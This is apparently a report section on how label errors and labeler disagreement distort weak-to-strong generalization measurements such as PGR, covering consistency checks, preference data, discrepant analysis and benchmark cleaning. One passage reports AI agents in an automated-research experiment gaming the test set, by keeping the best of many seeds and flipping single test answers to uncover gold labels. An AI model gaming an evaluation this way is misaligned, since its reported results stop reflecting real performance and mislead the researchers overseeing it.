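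| Task | With gold labels | With ordinary human labels | With the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Alpaca: which response is better? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Blogs: which author is male? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

The difference between gold and ordinary labels varies by task. In Alpaca, which contains pairs of chatbot responses, an ordinary label is one person's preference, and the gold label of a test item is the majority preference of four people. The model trained on its own labels scored 2.5 points higher than the one trained on single preferences. This lead is modest, since each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points with 933 test pairs.

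The blog task gives a clearer comparison because its gold labels don't depend on anyone's judgment of the text. Each item pairs a post by a man with one by a woman, and the bloggers reported their own gender. Wen and colleagues recruited five annotators, all native speakers with a lot of experience in reading and writing. The annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, while the model was right on about 80%.

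Suppose the researchers had not known who wrote the posts and had used the annotators' answers as gold labels, as many dataset makers would have had to do. Then 40% of the labels would have been wrong, so a perfect model would have scored 60%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would have scored 56%, barely better than guessing, if its errors were independent of the annotators'. Depending on how many errors it shared with the annotators, it could have scored anywhere from 40% to 80%. A model that exactly matched the annotators' answers would have scored 100%.

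Wen and colleagues also report cases in which human labels did better. In one task they constructed, the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not infer this rule, and its own labels were no better than chance. When they trained Claude 4 Sonnet to judge chatbot responses, 5,000 human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production gave better results on average than the model's own labels. So a student that disagrees with human labels may be more accurate than the labelers, or it may be applying a different criterion from the one they were given.

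### Whether label errors are too few to matter

A few percent of wrong labels can matter even when supervisor and ceiling are 15 or 30 points apart, because whether a student has caught up with its ceiling depends on the remaining gap between student and ceiling, which shrinks as training methods improve. The best median PGR that Burns and colleagues reported for language tasks was nearly 80%. If the full gap is 15 points, a student with a PGR of 80% is 3 points below its ceiling.

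On yes/no items, if the ceiling repeats more label errors than the student, its lead in score overstates its lead in accuracy by twice the difference. A difference of 1.5% of the items would therefore account for the whole 3-point lead, and the two models would be equally accurate. This is possible if at least 1.5% of the labels are wrong.

The same calculation applies to published experiments. For ImageNet it gives a range, because when the ceiling model repeats a wrong label, the student may be right or may have made a different mistake.

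| Experiment | Student's distance below the ceiling | Extra label errors that would explain all of it | Label error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, Qwen student | 15.5 points | 7.75% of items | Unmeasured |
| ImageNet, larger DINO student | 10.7 points | 5.4% to 10.7% | About 12% |
| ImageNet, smaller DINO student | 3.0 points | 1.5% to 3.0% | About 12% |

For SciQ, the objection is probably right. Label errors could explain the whole distance only if at least 7.75% of the labels were wrong and the ceiling had learned nearly all of the errors. For the smaller DINO student, there are four to eight times as many wrong labels as it would take to explain the whole distance, so the number of errors is no reason to dismiss the explanation. It could still be wrong, because the ceiling may have repeated few of those errors.

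### Why the score can't settle it

When a student and a gold label disagree on a yes/no item, one of them is wrong, but the student always loses the point. You therefore can't tell from the score whether a student is correcting its labelers or making mistakes of its own. If 8% of the labels are wrong, a student that scores 0.895 could have a true accuracy anywhere from 0.815, if it repeats all of the label errors, to 0.975, if it repeats none.

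More generally, if the score is at most 1 − e, true accuracy can be up to e above or below it. Above this limit, the higher a model scores, the more wrong labels it must match, so its highest possible true accuracy falls. With 8% of labels wrong, a model that scores 0.95 has a true accuracy of at most 0.97, and one that scores 1.00 has a true accuracy of exactly 0.92.

The answer options in a test can also hide what a model knows. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on 625 ImageNet images, offering the original label and three random wrong labels for each. It chose the original label 99.6% of the time. For 36 of the images, the relabeling team had found a single valid label that differed from the original, so the true answer was not among the options. When the team included both labels, GPT-4o chose the corrected one for 52% of these images. Its score on the first test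 was therefore partly due to the correct labels being missing. Yes/no items avoid this problem because the true answer is always available, but a student that gives it still loses the point when the gold label is wrong.

A model's confidence helps somewhat, but some labels in Nahum and colleagues' study were right even when models contradicted them with more than 95% confidence. Someone has to review the items to find out which disagreements are the student's mistakes.

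### What consistency checks add

For some tasks, no reviewer is good enough to say which answer is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for sets of answers that can't all be right. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and a reviewer can tell this without knowing anything about football.

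Researchers checked for inconsistent ratings from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result, so the ratings before and after should be the same. In 400,000 such tests, they differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%. On 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the expected result, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases. A club player could not say what the correct rating was, but could see that two different ratings for equivalent positions can't both be correct.

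A similar check would work on the multiple-choice questions that Burns and colleagues converted into yes/no items. Each question produces two items with different candidate answers. If only one option is correct, a student that says yes to both has made at least one mistake. A student that says no to both may be right, because the answer key may be wrong and the true answer may not be either candidate. If a student says yes to both items for 10% of the questions, at least 5% of its answers are wrong, so its true accuracy is at most 0.95. This bound doesn't depend on the gold labels, so it could rule out a claim that the student's true accuracy is 0.97 and label errors explain its low score. The check would be less reliable for HellaSwag, where some questions have several good endings.

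Consistency checks can't show that a student is better than its labelers. They can prove that some of its answers are wrong, but not which ones, and they can't prove that any answer is right. A student that answers no to every item passes the check above and is right about half the time. Whether a student passes also depends on how thoroughly the testers search. In some of the chess tests, a search designed to find inconsistent ratings found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

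A student that has learned its labelers' systematic mistakes may also pass a consistency check, because people can be consistently wrong. In the blog task, Wen and colleagues found that the annotators' answers never contradicted each other, but 40% of those on the test pairs were wrong.

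## Preferences and moral judgments used as gold labels

It is less clear what counts as a wrong gold label when the label records which of two chatbot responses someone preferred than when it records the answer to a science question. Labelers can hardly be mistaken about which response they preferred, unless they click the wrong button, but another labeler may prefer the other one. The reward-modeling labels that Burns and colleagues used record preferences of this kind. Labels for moral judgments, and for whether one sentence implies another, have some of the same difficulty.

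### Slips, biases and real disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One response has 356 words and the other 53. A labeler who chooses the longer one may have misread the question, which is a slip they would correct on a second look. They may have taken length as a sign of quality without checking whether the extra words were useful, which is a bias. Or they may want a thorough answer where someone else would want a quick one, which is a real disagreement and not a mistake by either person.

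A slip, a widely shared bias and a real disagreement can all produce the same recorded label. Extra labelers outvote a slip, but they repeat a shared bias, and a model can learn that bias. Where people disagree, there may be no true label, only a share of people who prefer each response.

A labeler's biases are often hard to tell from their tastes. One test is whether they would stand by their choice after someone pointed out the feature that had swayed them. A labeler who likes detail would still choose the more detailed response, but one who believed a response because it sounded confident, and then learned that it was false, probably wouldn't choose it again.

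Moral judgments raise the same problem. In the deontology task from ETHICS, the model must label an excuse as reasonable or unreasonable. Suppose a teacher asks for a pupil's homework, and the pupil replies that the family moved house at the weekend. A worker might misread the excuse, which is a slip, or accept anything politely worded, which is a bias. Two careful workers may also disagree about whether moving house excuses the missing homework. The agreement filter that Hendrycks and colleagues applied should have removed many such cases, but it would not remove labels that reflect a view most Mechanical Turk workers share and most other people reject. A student that gives most people's answer to such an item is marked wrong.

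Readers can also disagree about how much they may assume in language inference, even though it seems more objective. For example, some readers would say that "A man is playing a guitar on a street corner" implies "A musician is performing outdoors," while others would object that he might only be practicing.

Burns and colleagues used one such dataset, ANLI, which has three possible answers: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They merged "neither" with "contradicts" to get a yes/no task. This removes disagreement between those two answers, but it can leave a label that most readers would reject. Suppose four of ten readers say "implies", three say "neither" and three say "contradicts". If the dataset records the most common answer, the converted label is yes, although six of the ten would say no.

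### What disagreement does to a score

Suppose that on every item, 80% of labelers prefer one response and 20% prefer the other. Two labelers chosen at random both pick the majority's choice 64% of the time and both pick the minority's 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of items. If each item is labeled by one randomly chosen person, a model that always predicts the majority's choice scores 80% on average, and no model can be expected to do better on new labels.

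These labels act like gold labels with an error rate e of 20% relative to the majority view, so differences in accuracy shrink to 60% of their size. A supervisor, student and ceiling that match the majority on 70%, 82% and 88% of items would score 62.0%, 69.2% and 72.8% against these labels. If the labels' disagreement with the majority is independent of the models' errors, PGR is still 0.67, but measuring it with the same precision takes 2.8 times as many items.

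Labelers agree more on some items than on others, so the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the best possible score. If labelers were unanimous on 36% of items and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 68% of the time, but the best possible score would be 68%. In general, if two labelers agree at rate A, the best expected score lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

Labelers also agree more on some items than on others, and the items with more agreement count for more in PGR. If a share p of labelers takes the majority's side on an item, a model that sides with the majority scores an expected 2p − 1 points more on that item than a model that doesn't. The difference is 0.9 when 95% of labelers agree, 0.3 when 65% do, and zero when they are evenly split.

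Suppose 95% of annotators agree on the label for each item in one half of a test set, and 65% agree for each item in the other half. In both halves, the supervisor matches the majority label on 70% of items and the ceiling model matches it on 88%. A student that matches it on 88% of the clear items and 76% of the contested ones has recovered two-thirds of the gap overall, but its measured PGR is 0.83. Swapping the student's two accuracies lowers its measured PGR to 0.50.

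### Agreement in published preference data

OpenAI measured labeler agreement in two early projects on training with preferences. The labelers compared summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and responses to instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The last column applies the formula above.

| Who compared what | Two people agree | Best possible score against single labels |
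|---|---|---|
| Summaries: hired labelers | 72% | 72% to 83% |
| Summaries: researchers | 73% | 73% to 84% |
| Instructions: labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% | 73% to 84% |
| Instructions: a separate group of labelers | 77.3% | 77% to 87% |

The summarization project also gives some idea of where the disagreement came from. Taking the most common of three labels raised the labelers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If researchers' views vary in the same way as labelers', majority voting could add nothing when labelers are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and about six points when every pair has the same size of majority. The five-point gain suggests that most of the contested pairs had a majority view.

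Researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have come from one person noticing details that another missed, although people also tend to defer to each other when they discuss a choice.

Two groups of labelers can also apply different standards. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labelers only 46% of the time for summaries and 38% of the time for texts written to have a certain sentiment.

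Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in two newer datasets of paired chatbot responses. They counted a pair as divided if labelers preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Labelers were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four labelers per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. The researchers then classified samples of the divided pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair.

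| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors or defective text in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than labeling mistakes. The evidence is suggestive, but the classification shows only which feature divided the labelers, not whether those who chose the longer response wanted the detail or just assumed it was better because it was longer. A bias that every labeler shares wouldn't appear in the table, because it causes no disagreement.

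Some datasets report much higher agreement because their labels were filtered. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.791 after filtering removed about half of all annotations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They had collected three to five annotations for each comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if even those three differed widely.

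With yes/no votes, keeping the three of five votes that agree most would produce perfect agreement even if everyone voted at random, because at least three of five votes always match. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3, which uses a six-point scale and sometimes has only three annotators. But its kappa is computed only on the labels kept after filtering, and labelers would agree less often on a new set of responses.

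### Biases toward length and tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people judge a response partly by its tone. They first had crowd workers check 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten types of error, and had a separate group rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

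In a second experiment, they gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, or in simpler or more complex language. Crowd workers checked the 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 of them. Leaving out refusals, the shares marked as containing a factual error were:

| Requested tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
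| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone, so their figures have a sampling error of around five points, and they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But from cautious to assertive responses, the rate of errors reported by crowd workers fell while the rate reported by researchers rose, and sampling error is unlikely to fully explain this.

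Raters also gave assertive responses higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, since good responses may sound more assured. Raters preferred longer responses too, up to the length at which repetition became a problem.

Some evidence suggests that clear instructions help. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons that annotators wrote for their choices. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned stylistic factors, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views, which the paper attributes to instructing annotators to focus on substance. But an annotator who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will write that the response was accurate, so written reasons can't rule out this bias.

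Some preference benchmarks contain cruder patterns. Wang and colleagues note that in RewardBench, a test for reward models, the preferred answers to mathematics prompts put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it under an "Answer" heading. A model could therefore use the formatting to choose correctly without doing any mathematics.

### Why reward modeling recovered so little

With plain finetuning, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap (PGR) on the reward-modeling task, and almost never more than 20%. Random disagreement between labelers doesn't explain the low recovery, because it leaves PGR unchanged. Disagreement that varies between kinds of items can change PGR. But if the ceiling beats the supervisor on every kind of item, a measured PGR of 10% still means the student recovered 10% or less on at least one kind.

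Biases that the models learn from labelers could contribute. This is an inference, since the data are proprietary and nobody seems to have tested it on them. The supervisor and ceiling model both train on labelers' preferences, and people with the same habits presumably supplied the test labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that if the same people train and evaluate a model, a good result shows that the model fits their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what matters.

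Suppose 20% of the recorded preferences differ from the choices labelers would make on reflection, partly at random and partly through bias. The models' true accuracies, measured against those considered choices, are again 70%, 82% and 88%. If a model has learned the bias and repeats wrong labels on an extra 3% of items, its score rises by six points.

| Models that have learned the bias | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
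|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 69.2% | 72.8% | 0.67 |
| Ceiling | 62.0% | 69.2% | 78.8% | 0.43 |
| Supervisor and ceiling | 68.0% | 69.2% | 78.8% | 0.11 |
| All three | 68.0% | 75.2% | 78.8% | 0.67 |

If only the ceiling has learned the bias, PGR can't fall to 0.10 in this example. It would be 0.24 even if every one of the ceiling's mistakes matched a wrong label. PGR falls to 0.11 when the supervisor has also learned the bias and the student has not, but the student would have to drop a bias present in its own training labels. Larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors, but a preference for long responses must be one of the easier patterns to copy. If the student kept half the bias, PGR would be 0.39.

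Rival explanations have more direct evidence. One is that the student overfits to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues stopped training early on the language tasks but not on reward modeling, where stopping at the best gold score would have added about five points to PGR.

Another possible explanation is that the student doesn't readily represent the task. When Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without any preference labels, PGR rose by 10 to 20 points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Combining this step with the best stopping point brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, close to their results on other tasks. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned more from them than the task itself. Neither change altered the gold labels, so faults in those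 labels can't be the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modeling differs from the language tasks.

### Newer experiments on preference data

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. They used a small Qwen chat model as supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as student. The gold labels for training and for part of the test came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The other test labels came from two reward-model benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

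Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. A PGR of 0.97 means the student agreed with the recorded preferences almost as often as the ceiling did. The student could have done this by judging responses well, by sharing the labelers' biases, or both.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time, so they were also selecting methods on the test set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed the answer to a single test item and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the item's gold label whether or not that label was correct.

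The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tests, after the agents adjusted its settings. This is some evidence that it did more than exploit labelers' tastes, since those tests measure whether a solution is correct. Another top method improved results by only 0.5 points, within the noise, when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 and a different set of chat preferences. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew.

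Two other recent projects also start from human preferences. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak model learns from about 34,000 human choices, a fifth of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then labels the remaining pairs for the strong model. Wang and colleagues rate that dataset's quality as poor, partly because its makers used few quality controls. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) compares four training procedures that each start with a weak model trained on human-labeled preferences. In both projects, the weak model can pass labelers' biases on to the strong one.

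*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which a language model compares the responses. This avoids single human labels in scoring but introduces the judge's own biases. Zhang and colleagues found that such judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, and unduly penalize models for refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification of unclear ones.

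### One standard or the spread of answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that preference data should keep the spread of human answers. A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of people agreed, so models trained on it learn to predict a clear preference even where people disagree. One of their reward models, trained on majority-vote ratings from HelpSteer2, predicted a difference of 1.57 points between two responses when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Reward models that predict a range of ratings were much better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

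One reason to use a single standard is practical: a chatbot has to give one response, and an experiment has to score three models by the same rule. There is also little reason to preserve disagreements that come from labelers missing an error. Wang and colleagues excluded comparisons with large disagreement because either the task was too subjective or annotators had overlooked something important.

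To apply a single standard, researchers must also say what they are measuring. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so a preference could be right under one set of instructions and wrong under the other.

Whether to record a single label depends on what the labelers disagree about. If they disagree about whether a response contains a false claim, somebody should check the claim and record one answer. But a single label misrepresents labelers who disagree about how long the response should be.

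Researchers can keep the spread and still score every model by one rule. Suppose a share p of labelers prefers response A and a model predicts that share as x. The expected squared error against one labeler's choice is

p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first term is the same for every model, so it cancels out of the differences in PGR. The second term is smallest when the model predicts the true share. If 80% of labelers prefer A, a prediction of 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a prediction of 1 and 0.25 for 0.5. Accuracy gives predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 the same score. Squared error needs only one label per item, as long as there are enough items.

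Scoring predictions against the share of labelers who chose each response doesn't correct the labelers' biases. If 80% of labelers choose a response only because it is longer, the best-scoring prediction is still 0.8, and a student that ignores length will score worse.

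## Correcting the gold labels and what correction misses

Researchers can correct a wrong answer to a science question, but there may be no true label when people disagree about taste. The usual method of correction is adjudication, a fresh review that decides which of two conflicting answers is right. Auditors often review only the items on which a model disagrees with the gold label, so they miss any wrong label that the model agrees with.

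### Reviewing only the disagreements

Suppose that reviewers never make mistakes and check every yes/no item on which a model disagrees with the gold label. The model keeps the points it already had, m = a − e + 2j. It also gains a point on each item where it was right and the label was wrong, which is a share e − j of the items. Its new score is

(a − e + 2j) + (e − j) = a + j

This is too high by j, the share of items on which the model and the label make the same mistake.

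In the running example, 8% of labels are wrong and the true accuracies are 0.70, 0.82 and 0.88. The ceiling model repeats half of the label errors, and the other two models' errors are independent of the label errors. The table shows the scores after several kinds of review. Its third and fourth rows also assume that each model repeats label errors independently of the other two.

| Items reviewed | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
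|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.668 | 0.769 | 0.880 | 0.48 |
| Each model's own disagreements, used only for its own score | 0.724 | 0.834 | 0.920 | 0.56 |
| The student's disagreements, used for all three scores | 0.694 | 0.834 | 0.880 | 0.75 |
| All three models' disagreements, used for all three scores | 0.702 | 0.822 | 0.882 | 0.67 |
| (True accuracies) | 0.700 | 0.820 | 0.880 | 0.67 |

When reviewers check each model's disagreements separately, PGR rises from 0.48 to 0.56 but stays below the true 0.67. The difference between two original scores includes the difference in j twice. This review removes only one of the two, so half of the distortion remains.

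The review can even make a single score less accurate. The ceiling's original score of 0.88 was exactly right because the model lost four points to wrong labels and gained four by repeating other wrong labels. The review restores the four lost points but doesn't remove the four undeserved ones, so the new score is four points too high. In general, the original score is off by the difference between e and 2j, and the reviewed score is off by j. The review therefore makes a score more accurate only if the model repeats fewer than a third of the label errors.

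A researcher who suspects that a student is better than its labelers might review only the answers on which the student was marked wrong. That raises PGR to 0.75, which is too high, because the reviewers correct every label that wrongly marked down the student but not all the labels that wrongly marked down the other models.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against it and gives an example. A new test and an established one agree on 211 of 220 patients. A definitive test shows that the new one was right on eight of the nine disagreements, so correcting the established test's results for those eight patients raises the agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests are also wrong on seven of the 211 patients on whom they agree. The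 new test is therefore right on only 212 patients, or 96.4%. The corrected agreement count of 219 also includes the seven shared errors, as the formula a + j predicts.

The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement. On average, a coin toss would settle half of the nine disagreements in the new test's favor, raising the figure to about 98%. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) concludes that the bias is usually upward, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says the method is typically not recommended because it is biased. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, however, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) note that either the original or the resolved estimate may be closer to the truth, depending on how the errors overlap.

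Reviewing the disagreements shows whether a student is more accurate than its labelers, because items on which both are right or both are wrong affect their scores equally. In the FDA example, the new test is right in eight disagreements and wrong in one, so it is right on exactly seven more patients than the established test. Within one test set, this difference in overall accuracy is exact if the reviewers are right. The FDA cautions that such a comparison can't measure how much better the new test is, which is true of its sensitivity and specificity (its accuracy on sick and on healthy patients) and of its accuracy on other groups of patients.

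Large audits of machine-learning datasets also miss errors that models share with the labelers. When Beyer and colleagues relabeled ImageNet's validation set, they kept the original label without review wherever every model agreed with it, as Nahum and colleagues did with their text datasets. They reviewed 24,889 of the 50,000 images, so any wrong label that all the models repeated stayed in the other half. Reviewing only the images where EVA-02 disagreed with the label would have missed about a third of ImageNet's wrong labels, because EVA-02 makes the same mistakes.

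### Pooling the reviews and sampling the agreements

Researchers can remove this bias from PGR by pooling the corrections from all three models into one answer key. The only wrong labels left are those that all three models repeat. Each of these credits every model with one undeserved correct answer, so it doesn't affect the differences between their scores. The fourth row of the table therefore has the right PGR, although its scores are still 0.2 points too high.

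The error cancels only for models whose disagreements the reviewers checked. If a researcher later scores a fourth model with the same key, that model may lose points on wrong labels that the first three all repeated.

A pooled review can be a lot of work. In the example, the supervisor alone disagrees with 33% of the labels. If the three models' errors were unrelated, at least one model would disagree with the label on about 52% of items. Reviewers would therefore have to check between 3,300 and 5,200 items in a test set of 10,000. If two reviewers checked each item and took 67 seconds per label, as Northcutt and colleagues' experts did, the review would take roughly 125 to 190 hours of their combined time.

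Correcting PGR alone takes fewer reviews. If all three models give the same answer to an item, it adds the same amount to each score, whatever its true label. Reviewers therefore only need to check a random sample of the items on which the models disagree with one another. In the example, with unrelated errors, sampling 1,000 of these items would add a standard error of about 0.05 to PGR, compared with a bias of 0.19 in the original PGR.

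To estimate the models' true accuracies as well, reviewers must also check some items on which the models agree with the label. For the ceiling, j is 4% of all items and the model agrees with the label on 88%, so about 4.5% of its agreed items are shared errors. A random sample of 500 would contain about 23 of them. The estimate of j is then

0.88 × 23/500 = 0.040

with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Subtracting it from the reviewed score of 0.92 gives the true accuracy of 0.88. A much smaller sample would be risky. With 50 items, reviewers would expect to find about two shared errors, and in one sample out of ten they would find none.

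The FDA accepts this design for medical tests, as long as the analysis accounts for the uneven sampling. Hawkins and colleagues worked out the estimates and standard errors. In their hypothetical example, two tests sort 3,000 patients into four groups by whether each result is positive or negative, and a definitive test then checks 200 patients from each group. The new test appeared to detect 90% of cases when compared with the established test, but the corrected estimate is 95.6%. The 800 definitive tests gave about the same precision as 1,450 would have on patients chosen without this sorting.

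### Reviewers who see the model's answer or share its mistakes

All these calculations assume perfect reviewers. Suppose reviewers in a pooled review miss half of the wrong labels, whether or not a model repeats them. PGR is then 0.56, no better than if perfect reviewers had checked each model's disagreements separately. Reviewers could miss this many if they share the labelers' misconceptions, which is likely if they come from the same crowd and follow the same instructions.

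Choosing reviewers matters as much as choosing items. Before discussion, the two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study agreed on 75.7% of the items they reviewed, and afterwards they agreed on 93.2%. Mechanical Turk workers who labeled text from the same four datasets agreed with each other 60.5% of the time, barely more than would be expected by chance, so a second round of their labels would hardly have corrected the first. The experts' labels from before the discussion are worth keeping, because people tend to defer to each other when they discuss.

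Showing reviewers a model's suggestion adds another bias. Northcutt and colleagues' crowd workers accepted the suggested label more often than experts did. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators one model's 20 most likely classes and another model's boxes to help them notice objects they might have missed. They acknowledge that these predictions may influence the annotators. In their second round of checks, the suggestions come from multimodal language models, and these suggestions may be better but could also be more persuasive.

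Model suggestions may be worth the risk for an image with many objects. On a yes/no item, reviewers learn little from a suggestion except which answer the model chose, so they can work blind, without seeing the gold label or any model's answer. Mixing in the sample of agreed items also keeps them from assuming that every item is in dispute. If they need suggestions, they can record a blind answer first, and the suggestions should come from a model outside the comparison.

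### The range of PGR without an audit

Without reviews, only arithmetic limits j. It can't exceed e or 1 − a, and it also has a lower limit. The items on which the label is wrong and the model is right, a share e − j, are also among those the model gets right, so e − j can't exceed a. Together these conditions give

max(0, e − a) ≤ j ≤ min(e, 1 − a)

The lower limit is zero for any reasonably accurate model, so true accuracy can be up to e above or below the score, unless the score exceeds 1 − e.

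The highest possible PGR occurs when the student's true accuracy is e above its score and the other two models' true accuracies are e below theirs. The student's gain is then larger by 2e and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is unchanged. The lowest occurs when all three shifts go the other way. The limits are therefore

(measured gain ± 2e) / measured gap

provided that both results lie between 0 and 1. With the original scores from the running example, the gain is 10.1 points, the gap is 21.2 and the measured PGR is 0.48.

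| Assumed label error rate | Lowest possible PGR | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 2% | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 4% | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 8% | −1.1 | 1.9 |

The simple formula fails in the last row, where the models' ranking could change, so those limits come from trying all the extreme combinations. If we know only that 8% of the labels are wrong, we can infer almost nothing about PGR. A lower error rate narrows the range. If 2% of the SciQ labels in Lang and colleagues' experiment were wrong, the correct PGR could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.60, compared with the 0.46 they measured, before allowing for sampling error.

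The extremes are improbable, and the models' answers can rule some of them out. If the student and the ceiling disagree on only 3% of items, their values of j can't differ by more than three points. This check is most useful for students that answer much like their ceilings.

### Computed answers and expert-checked questions

Researchers can also choose tasks whose labels need little correction. A program can compute the answer to an arithmetic problem, run code against tests or evaluate a chess position. These labels are easy to produce in large numbers, and an annotator's misconceptions don't affect them. They can still be wrong or incomplete if the tests reject valid solutions or a chess puzzle file lists only one of several winning moves. The larger drawback is that such tasks cover a narrow range. An experiment on chess can't show how a student model handles the mistakes people make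 when they judge an argument or a summary.

Researchers can also have experts check the questions. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that outsiders can't easily find the answers online. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right after searching for more than 30 minutes on average. Experts in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after excluding questions they later identified as flawed. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

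Even this selection left some doubtful answers. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), 20 experts, most with relevant doctorates, worked through the Diamond questions again. They disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 (3.5%), and one of the original validators had already doubted several of those. If all seven answer keys are wrong, converting the questions to yes/no items would give a label error rate of about 2.4%. Requiring two experts to agree with the key removes most careless errors, but not mistakes that both experts share with the writer.

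*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for wrong labels in the pattern of models' answers, treats the GPQA labels as correct because non-experts can't reliably judge them. Its method still flagged six of 165 GPQA items. On these, weaker models answer almost at random, while stronger ones settle on the same plausible alternative to the labeled answer. A wrong label would produce this pattern, but so would a well-designed distractor, and only a specialist could tell which it is.

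Expert-checked sets are also small. In the running example, if errors were independent and the labels perfect, a test set of 198 items would give a standard error of about 0.18 for PGR, nearly as large as the bias in the uncorrected score. The other 250 GPQA questions are too few to train a supervisor on one half and then a student on the other.

Larger sets of expert questions can have more disputed answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. After removing or revising suspicious questions, the project audited a new sample of 200 and estimated that experts still disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. A reviewing expert can be wrong too, so this is not an error rate. Disagreement is often higher in health and medicine. The project plans a regularly updated version that includes corrections from users.

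### Cleaned versions of existing test sets

Cleaning an existing dataset keeps its size and subject matter, and later researchers can reuse the work. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, and GSM8K-Platinum is the cleaned version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Leading models still failed some elementary problems after the cleaning, so label errors did not explain all their mistakes.

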